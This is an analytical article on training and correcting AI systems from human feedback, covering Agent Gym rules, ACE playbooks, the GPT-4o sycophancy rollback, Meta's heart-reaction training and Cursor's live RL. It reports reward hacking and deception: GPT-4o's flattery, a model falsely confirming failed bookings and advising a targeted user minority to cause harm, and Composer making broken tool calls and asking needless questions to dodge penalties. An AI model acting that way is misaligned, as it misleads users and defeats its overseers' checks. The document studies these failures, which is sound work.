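Anthropic's engineers could repair Claude Code themselves, but someone in an accounts department who notices that an agent has wrongly rejected an invoice usually has to explain the problem to an engineer, who edits the prompt or code and releases a new version. Agent Gym, a Google Cloud framework from August 2026, lets that person turn the correction into a rule instead.

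*Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to an agent that processes invoices in nine stages and saves a file after each one. The agent's weights, prompt and code stay the same. The rules run on the agent's output, and the harness keeps the original output alongside the corrected one.

### From a correction to a rule

Suppose the agent rejects a plumber's invoice because it came without a work authorization form, but the company doesn't require that form for emergencies. A reviewer opens the case, sees the decision and the result of each validation step, and writes that emergency jobs don't need the form. A language model drafts a rule from this comment, the case, the existing rules and the company's rules book, which describes how the agent should decide.

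Every rule has conditions and an action, and it applies only when all the conditions hold. Here the conditions might be that the decision is "reject", that the reason contains "work authorization" and that the service category is "emergency". Agent Gym has 21 condition operators, including equality, text patterns, numeric comparison, list membership and checks for empty fields. A condition can also refer to another field of the same case, such as the vendor's name. Ordinary code evaluates the conditions, so the same output always gives the same result.

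Actions come in three tiers. Tier 1 sets a field to a fixed value. Tier 2 uses a language model to work out new values for particular fields. If the agent stopped too early, tier 3 has a language model continue from that point. The plumber's invoice needs tier 3 because the agent rejected it before checking things like whether the amounts add up.

Before the reviewer approves the draft rule, a program checks that it is well formed and matches the plumber's invoice, then tests it on a sample of past cases. If the rule misses the plumber's invoice, the model loosens the conditions. If it matches cases it shouldn't, the model adds conditions, such as a vendor name or a range of amounts. After three rounds, the reviewer gets the rule anyway, with a warning if unwanted matches remain. Once the reviewer approves, the program checks for conflicts with existing rules, backs up the rule base and saves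 the rule with the approver's name and the date. The rule then applies to later invoices.

### Finding violations without an answer key

New invoices usually have no known right answer, so a second agent, the investigator, compares each decision with the rules book. Code first checks simple things, such as whether the agent skipped a required step. A language model then looks for other violations. The investigator reports a violation only if the model finds it in three separate runs, so one clean run clears the case. In Conffab's *Evaluation Precedes Evolution*, a 2026 conference talk, co-author Tanya Dixit explains that false alarms waste staff time and annoy vendors, while later checks can still catch a bad invoice.

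The triple check reduces false alarms but misses more real violations. If the model wrongly flags 10% of good cases, three independent runs would all flag only 0.1% of them. But if it detects 80% of real violations, three such runs would all detect only 51%. Runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so both effects are probably smaller in practice.

The investigator also gives each case a compliance score, and a score below 60% stops the case before the correction rules run. A rule written to repair a serious mistake might therefore never run.

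Dixit says a compliance score above 80% turned out to be a poor target, because an agent could reach it by sending everything to a person. The team now aims to increase the number of invoices that need no manual intervention. An agent could raise that number by paying every invoice, so the team would also need to track how many payments were wrong.

### What the paper tested

The published evidence for Agent Gym consists of a working implementation and software tests covering the operators, the actions, the conflict detection and the check on past cases. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues don't report accuracy figures, the number of invoices or results from live use, and they had no baseline or control group. We therefore can't tell from the paper whether the agent makes fewer mistakes with the rules than without them.

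Dixit's slides describe the invoice work as production use in regulated finance, and Google Cloud's *Self-evolving agents*, a conference listing, advertises case studies on finance workflows. Neither compares the agent with and without its rules. A company could run this comparison fairly easily by freezing the rules on a certain date, processing later invoices with and without them, and having staff decide which results are right.

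### Why a new rule needs other cases

Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues say their checks guarantee that a rule is correct before a person approves it. What the program actually counts is unwanted matches in a sample. Let q be the share of the agent's outputs that contain a certain error, h the share of those that the rule fixes, and f the share of all other outputs that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = q·h − (1 − q)·f

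Suppose 1% of 10,000 invoices have the error, and the rule fixes 90% of them but spoils 2% of the rest. It fixes 90 invoices and spoils 198. A sample of 50 other past invoices would have a 36% chance of containing no spoiled ones. If the model has already tightened the conditions against that sample, finding no spoiled invoices in it is even weaker evidence that the rule is safe.

Tightening can also make a rule useless. Adding the plumber's name might remove every unwanted match, but the rule would then miss the next plumber. Each rule therefore needs similar test cases that it should fix and neighboring ones that it should leave alone. Because code evaluates the conditions, Agent Gym could try them on every stored case with little compute, and staff would need to review only the matches.

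*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about cancer trials. The system used corrections to its answers on 299 questions to write and check 24 small programs for working out facts that the tables didn't list, such as a drug's class. On 1,201 other questions, its F1 score, which penalizes both missing and wrong answers, rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. The programs also worked on trials that had played no part in the corrections, where accuracy rose from 84.1% to 90.5%. But the corrections came from an answer key, and real reviewers would be less consistent.

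The questions fell into 31 families. In one family, 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, which block the growth of blood vessels, F1 fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system reused a rule it had learned for a similar family. Those questions make up 1.4% of the test, so the drop lowered the average by only about 1.3 points. A release gate based only on the average would have missed the problem, but separate scores for each family would have exposed it. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that experts must approve learned rules, but that might not have been enough here, since a rule can look sensible to someone thinking about the family it came from.

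Side effects can also be small. In *RuleChef* (2026), a system that uses readable rules to label items in text, people gave one sentence of feedback on each of three rules. One correction was to stop treating case numbers such as 1432/03 as quantities. F1 for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6, while F1 for a category without feedback fell from 40.4 to 37.7.

### Lessons in the agent's instructions

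Some corrections, such as advice on how to search a file system, are hard to express as conditions on fields. An agent can keep these as written lessons in its instructions. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, ACE, that builds a "playbook" of such lessons. A generator attempts a task, a reflector draws lessons from the trace and the result, and a curator turns the lessons into short entries, which code then adds to the playbook. The playbook carries over to new tasks, unlike Reflexion's notes, which help with another attempt at the same task.

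ACE adds entries one at a time because rewriting the whole text can erase most of it. With an earlier method, a model rewrote 18,282 tokens of accumulated lessons as 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no lessons.

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, where agents do everyday tasks in simulated apps. ACE raised the average score of an agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA, the prompt optimizer that Nubank used for its judges, reached 46.4%. These scores come from held-out tasks, the kind of evidence that Agent Gym lacks.

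ACE gets its feedback from answer keys or from running code, not from human reviewers. On AppWorld, the agent could see whether its code worked, and it reached 57.2% even without an answer key. It gets no such signal when labeling figures in financial reports. When ACE learned while doing that task, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% with an answer key but fell to 67.3% without one.

A playbook can tolerate some bad lessons. Zhang and colleagues told the reflector to write harmful lessons at regular intervals while it learned the same financial task from a training set. Accuracy was 78.3% with no harmful lessons, 76.1% with one at every fifth step, and 66.7% with one at every step. Occasional mistakes by reviewers may therefore do limited harm to a playbook if most of the other feedback is right.

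Even a correct lesson helps only if the agent follows it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected corrections from real sessions with coding agents, such as a request to delete temporary files before finishing. It then tested six models on new tasks, with 29 checks of whether the agent did what the user had asked.

| How the agent received past corrections | Checks passed |
|---|---|
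| Not at all | 31.6% |
| A memory system that retrieves related corrections | 42.5% |
| All the rules, written in the prompt | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, written in the prompt | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with stated limits, checked during the task | 70.1% |

Picking out the relevant rules made no difference, so the last gain probably came mostly from the checking. But the final version also wrote the rules in a more structured form, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. In a further test with simulated users, TellOnce violated fewer of their preferences on new tasks than four alternatives did, but its violation rate still ranged from 12.6% to 68.8%, depending on the model and benchmark.

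### A sensible instruction that does harm

An Agent Gym rule affects only cases that meet its conditions, while an instruction in the prompt is present in every case and can change behavior unintentionally.

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested this with two small models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, on three tasks: extracting data in a strict format, answering from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions. Each task had 30 cases. Commey compared the original prompt with four changed versions, one of which simply added generic rules to the end. Qwen 2.5 passed the following numbers of cases:

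| Task | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Full "improved" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Answering with citations | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Following instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Total out of 90 | 50 | 48 | 65 |

The generic rules barely change the total, although they make the agent much better at one task and much worse at another. The full prompt is riskier because a team that looked only at the total would release it and lose ten of the 26 good answers with citations. When Commey tried guidance worded to avoid conflicts with each task's requirements, Qwen 2.5 passed 21 of the citation cases, better than 9 but still below the original 26.

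The same generic rules raised Llama 3's citation passes from 19 to 22, so a prompt that harms one model may not harm another, though a difference of three cases could be chance. Commey ran each case only once, generated many of the cases from templates, and used a grader that checked for citation marks and expected words. The drop from 26 to 9 is unlikely to be chance, but its size is weak evidence about larger models. Anthropic's instruction to shorten Claude Code's replies did cause a smaller drop in two much stronger models.

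### Conflicting reviewers and outdated rules

Suppose a second reviewer thinks that emergency jobs over $500 do need the form. Agent Gym checks for duplicate identifiers, clashing priorities and overlapping rules, so it can flag the two reviewers' rules, but it can't determine which reviewer is right about company policy. Only one rule can apply within a given scope, so one reviewer's rule would apply to every such invoice, perhaps without the other reviewer noticing. It would be safer to show both reviewers the past invoices on which their rules give different results and have them settle the policy first. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues do require several people to approve changes to the rules book itself, and suggest a second approval for individual rules in some cases.

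TellOnce keeps the preferences of a single user, which makes conflicts simpler. It compares new feedback with the existing rules, then revises, replaces or adds to them. If a rule's meaning is unclear, TellOnce leaves it inactive. In a company, the most recent comment isn't necessarily right.

Rules also go out of date. A tier 1 rule might set the tax rate to 10% because the agent used to misread it. If the rate changes, or a newer model reads it correctly, the rule will overwrite right answers with wrong ones. Agent Gym lets staff switch off a rule without deleting it, but it doesn't yet track how each rule performs or schedule old ones for review. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues propose flagging rules that have stopped matching any cases, but the tax rule would still match often and so wouldn't be flagged. They also propose recording whether each correction turned out to be right, which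 would reveal the problem. A team could also process recent invoices with one rule switched off at a time and see whether the results improve.

Playbooks need the same upkeep. ACE counts how often the agent marked each entry as helpful or harmful, and Zhang and colleagues describe merging duplicates and pruning old entries. But *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that the current software only adds entries and doesn't prune effectively, so that study capped the playbook at 100 entries. The cap doesn't identify which lessons are wrong. Still, people can read a playbook or a rule base and remove a bad entry, which is much harder once a company has trained the correction into the model's weights.

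## Training on user ratings: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A bad reward signal can affect any conversation, unlike a bad rule in Agent Gym. In April 2025, OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o partly on ratings from ChatGPT's users. It flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. This was an update to a chatbot, not an agent, but few companies have documented a feedback loop's failure so fully. Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but compared its second statement to a good postmortem of a service outage.

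According to that second statement, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. Agreement is often appropriate. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, define sycophancy as agreement with a claim, preference or self-assessment that should be corrected or resisted.

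### How ratings become part of a reward

During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's signals cover questions such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company hasn't published its formula, but the simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum:

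total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Each r is the score from one signal, and each w is that signal's weight. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Among other changes, it also altered how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user wants to put her savings into a food truck, but her own figures show a loss on every meal. A candid response points out the loss, and a flattering one calls the plan inspired. The primary signal gives the candid response 0.9 and the flattering one 0.6. A second signal, which predicts users' ratings, gives them 0.5 and 0.9, and a third, for warmth, gives them 0.6 and 0.8.

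| Weights (primary / ratings / warmth) | Candid response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 / 0 / 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 / 0 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 / 0 / 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The candid response scores higher if the developers add either new signal alone, but lower if they add both. A lead of 0.06 is enough to influence the model, because training favors the higher-scoring response each time a choice like this comes up. The warmth signal is invented, and OpenAI's other changes were of different kinds. But OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and it says that each change in this update had looked beneficial individually.

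### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring usage and feedback, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. The full rollback began on Monday, April 28, and took about 24 hours. On April 29, CEO Sam Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

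The rollback restored a version from late March. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. A release gate that only compares a candidate with the incumbent can't detect that the incumbent is already too sycophantic. If each version is slightly more flattering than the last, every comparison may look acceptable.

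### What the checks showed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. No deployment test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it.

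The A/B test was favorable too. OpenAI uses such tests to compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily.

Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI says that testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Perhaps both accounts are true, and the discussion never became a formal test result.

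OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, citing users' positive response in the A/B test, and later called that decision wrong.

Because the A/B test assigned users at random, it is good evidence that the new model caused the higher ratings, but not that users were better off. Training had pushed the model toward responses that people rate highly, and the test then used ratings to measure the result. Similarly, when agents wrote their own tests for Atari games, a mistaken idea of success could shape both the program and the test. Counting return visits as well may not help much, because people may return to a chatbot that flatters them. In experiments described in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot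 were more likely to think they were right in a conflict and to say they would use it again.

An A/B test can measure sycophancy if someone adds a grader for it. OpenAI later did this for GPT-5, according to the system card quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT-5s Are Alive*. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model.

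### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and formally treat behavior problems, including those involving personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking a launch on qualitative evidence even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

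Letting testers' impressions block a release would probably have stopped this update. It will also stop some good updates, and OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people tire of flattery, but if flattery keeps them coming back, a long-term measure based on continued use would reward it too.

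### Meta's test of different weights

In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes together probably caused the shift and that user ratings likely amplified it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation from inside the company, that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to retrain the model leaving out one change at a time, and neither account mentions such an experiment.

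To test the effect of user ratings alone, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight training gave to "love" reactions, the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a response. They first trained a smaller model on a million examples to predict which responses would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, so raising the weight on hearts from 0 to 0.3 reduced helpfulness from 70% to 54% of the total weight.

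| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from live users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often add a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one in the training data. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes right after a user had said hello. With the highest weight, it sometimes repeated its farewell turn after turn. Han and colleagues saw no repetition at the middle weight and consider that version a healthy balance, but its rate of goodbyes had nearly tripled. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

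The 28% gain is clearly more than chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19% and the calculation treats every prompt as independent. The same assumption produced many false alarms when Ren and Ahn tested their release gate.

The model that predicts hearts also worked very well as an offline test. Across ten earlier chat models, the average score it gave each one correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users, which is much stronger evidence of a link than Nubank had for its judges. But a team choosing a release by this score alone would have picked the version with the most goodbyes. Han and colleagues recommend using the score only together with checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

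A later Meta team decided against using such predictions directly as a reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the team's model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that users often don't give a thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question, but often give one at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore gives higher scores to long answers than to questions, and to flattery than to substance. The team still uses these predictions to help choose among candidate responses for its training data, where they have less influence.

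Nie and colleagues' main reward came from people's choices between pairs of responses, and it had a similar weakness. For version 12, a reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new version higher than the old one 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large difference between the two reward models' results, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning.

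### Simulated users who reward bad behavior

Training on user ratings can in principle produce worse behavior than flattery and needless goodbyes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and training made well-rated behavior more likely and badly rated behavior less likely. The conversations began from about 128,000 starting points in four settings: therapy, booking travel, advice on risky choices, and politics.

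In the booking setting, the model acted as an agent whose tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, just as the online shop's agent might promise a refund that the payment system never issued. In the therapy setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those simulated users rated encouragement highly.

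Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful answers. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful advice, while still giving the others sound advice. The average rating would not reveal the problem, since these users were pleased with the advice they got.

Two remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up 75% of it, did little to reduce harmful behavior in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on public safety benchmarks. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. The filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of traveling instead. Standard sycophancy tests often showed no change after training on ratings, and they showed no difference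 from the original model when only 2% of users rewarded harm.

Williams and colleagues designed simulated users who would reward harmful behavior, so their results don't show how many real people would do the same. They argue that a small minority is enough to cause the problem, and the 2% experiment supports this, at least for models of this size. They found similar problems with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

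Real people's preference for agreement seems to be weak on average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, graded how agreeable the responses were in three public datasets in which people had chosen between answers. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, the preferred answer was more agreeable 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 10.6 points in a dataset from paid workers and 1.5 in one from five countries that was designed to capture diverse values. But when users had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in the five-country dataset.

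These were choices between two answers, not thumbs ratings, and a language model judged how agreeable each answer was. Still, the results fit OpenAI's cautious statement that feedback can "sometimes" favor agreeable responses. How much flattery a model learns probably depends on who rates its answers and what the conversations are about.

### What ratings can reveal

Users' reactions also exposed the fault in GPT-4o within about two days of the full release, whereas Anthropic's faults that August took weeks to expose. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and many of those who complained described the problem in words, which is far more informative than a thumbs-down. They were also judging the chatbot's personality over a weekend of use, and someone who enjoys one compliment may tire of repeated ones.

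In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much written feedback helps models improve a response. They took 1,000 real conversations in which a user had objected to a response, and asked two models to improve it with and without the objection. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% and 26%. The comparison somewhat favors the revisions made with feedback, because a revision counted as successful if it addressed that same feedback. The automated grader also agreed only weakly with a human check on these conversations, with a kappa of 0.24.

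LLM judges often missed the improvement. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, a strong judge preferred it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this bias may explain earlier disappointing results, such as those in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), where training on feedback from chat logs helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

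Written objections still need sorting before anyone trains on them. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that feedback is useful in that conversation but isn't a reason to make every recipe vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort the objections, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Explicit reactions are also scarce. Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages, so it is tempting to use their behavior instead, such as whether they continue a conversation.

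## Training on user behaviour: Cursor's coding models

The company behind Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains its models on how programmers respond to their output. If a programmer accepts a suggestion, deletes an edit or complains in the next message, the company can turn that reaction into a reward. This implicit feedback takes no extra effort from the user, unlike the ratings that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but the company has to decide what each action means.

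### Learning when to suggest code

Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. The model often can't predict the next edit from the code so far, and wrong suggestions are distracting, so it also has to learn when to show nothing.

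One solution is a separate filter. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to sometimes suggest nothing.

In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the average reward for making a suggestion is

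0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average, which is better than silence. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15. To maximize its reward, the model should therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 would raise the threshold to 40%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

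The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and programmers would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. Tab could also have replaced some long, useful suggestions with short, obvious ones, which these two figures would not show.

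### Why the data must come from the current version

Tab learns by a policy gradient method. The model chooses its suggestions partly at random, and each observed suggestion changes the weights in proportion to

reward × ∇ log π(suggestion | code)

Here π is the probability the model gave to that suggestion, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that probability. A rejected suggestion has a negative reward, so it moves the weights the other way. Averaged over many suggestions, these changes point toward a higher reward, but only if the suggestions are on-policy, meaning they came from the model now being trained.

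Suppose Tab suggests whole functions only where the next lines are obvious, and programmers accept 40% of these suggestions. Training makes the model suggest whole functions more often, including in less obvious places, where programmers accept only 10%. The old data contain few suggestions from those places, so another update on the same data would make the model suggest whole functions even more often. Data from the new version would show that it already suggests them too often.

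Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar loop for Composer, the model behind its coding agent, which can search a project, edit its files and run commands. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent. Lyft had the same difficulty when its simulated customers proved more patient than real ones.

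Each cycle starts with a version of Composer in live use. The editor records how users respond, and Cursor's software converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Training then adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor runs regression tests on the updated model and, if they show no significant decline, releases it and starts the next cycle. Each cycle takes about five hours, so users could get four or five versions in a day.

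One of the tests is CursorBench. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Naman Jain describes it as a set of tasks from real sessions, mostly by the company's own engineers. A tool traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which gives each task a known solution. The requests are short and often vague, as programmers' requests tend to be. Cursor refreshes the set every few months.

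These tests have two weaknesses as a release gate. First, they cover some behaviour poorly. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, acknowledges that existing benchmarks don't capture communication style well. Second, small declines could add up unnoticed, as flattery may have done in GPT-4o. Cursor's frequent releases would speed this up. If the tests can't detect drops smaller than 2 points and each version loses 0.1 points, the model could lose 2 points in about four days without any single release failing. Comparing each candidate with a version from several weeks earlier, as well as with the current one, would make such a decline easier to see.

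Benchmark tasks can also leak into training. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, a July 2026 model that Cursor and SpaceXAI trained together had an advantage on CursorBench because an old copy of Cursor's code had accidentally entered the training data. Cursor doesn't know how large the advantage was.

### What the live test measured

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the loop's changes had the following effects:

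| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or confidence intervals, and they don't say whether the percentages are relative. If they are relative, and 10% of conversations had a dissatisfied follow-up before the change, about 9.7% had one afterwards. Each group would need more than 70,000 independent conversations for a difference that small to be twice its standard error. Cursor may well have had enough users, but many conversations come from the same people, the same problem that caused so many false alarms in Ren and Ahn's experiment.

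*Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) explains how Cursor measures similar outcomes when it tests changes to the harness. Its "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's code changes still in the user's project after fixed periods. A language model also reads the user's next messages for signs that the code works, such as a request for another feature, or that it doesn't, such as a pasted error report.

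The share of edits that users keep can rise because the agent writes better code or because it avoids edits that users might reject. Tab's results included the number of suggestions, which made it possible to check for the second cause. The published results for Composer don't include the number of edits, and at one point Composer did learn to avoid making them.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer sometimes writes an invalid tool call, for example one with a missing argument. Cursor originally discarded these cases from the training data, so an invalid call let Composer avoid the negative reward it could get for a failed attempt. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

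Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the agent has a 20% chance of completing a task. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Training didn't have to reward broken calls directly to make them more likely. Each time it made a failed attempt less likely, the alternatives became more likely, including broken calls, which it never discouraged. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

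Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered this fault, but Cursor has alerts that could catch one like it. Heule and Katz describe an alert that goes off when expected errors, such as invalid arguments, rise well above the baseline rate for that combination of tool and model. But if engineers update the baseline often and the habit grows slowly over many versions, the baseline could rise along with it.

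The second fault was that Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, since a vague request can lead to a lot of unwanted code, but an agent should normally stop gaining from extra questions at some point. Because of a quirk in the reward, Composer never did. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had done nothing. Engineers noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilized, but the company hasn't published the new formula.

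Both faults gave Composer a way to get zero instead of a negative reward. Tab also gets zero when it makes no suggestion, but this is deliberate, because silence is often the best choice and a good suggestion earns more. For an agent asked to fix a bug, doing nothing is rarely the best choice. Meta's chatbot, trained on heart reactions, learned to ask fewer questions instead of more, so asking questions can become too rare or too common depending on the reward.

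### Do real users make cheating harder to hide?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, since it can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects data or calculates rewards. But they argue that cheating is also more likely to be noticed, because real users object when their work goes badly, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Cursor can then treat each hack as a report of a bug in its training system.

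How models behave in simulations offers some support for this. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says the model can sometimes work out that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a higher reward. Tricks that work only in a simulation stop being useful when training uses real sessions.

The two known hacks support the argument less well. Engineers watching the edit rate noticed the problem with the clarifying questions. Users presumably found some of the questions annoying, but their reactions did not lower the reward enough to stop the behaviour. The company's claim that a higher reward means a better model holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want", and a reward hack is a case where it doesn't.

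Users can also object only to faults they notice. The simulated travelers in Williams and colleagues' experiment, for example, rewarded false booking confirmations. A programmer would soon notice that Composer hadn't edited a file, but might not notice that it had weakened a test. Live training exposes customers to a hack before anyone fixes it, while a hack in a simulation can stay inside the company. The argument is therefore strongest for faults that quickly disrupt a user's work, and Cursor still needs separate checks for other faults.

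### What a kept edit leaves out

A programmer may keep an edit because it is good, because it looks good or because nobody read it closely. Suppose Composer is writing a program to import customer records and could handle damaged records in two ways. One version stops with an error message, and the other silently skips the record. With the first version, the user may paste the error into the chat, which counts against the agent. With the second, the user sees no error, keeps the code and moves on. The second version would score better on both of Cursor's signals, even if the missing records cause serious trouble a month later.

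Users also delete good code, for example when their plans change. This makes the signal noisier, but should affect both versions of the agent in an A/B test about equally. Hidden faults are more harmful, because training can make them more common while the measured results improve.

Waiting longer before counting an edit as kept would catch more of these faults, but it conflicts with the need for fresh data. At five hours per cycle, a bug found three weeks later was written by a model about 100 versions older than the current one, which may behave quite differently.

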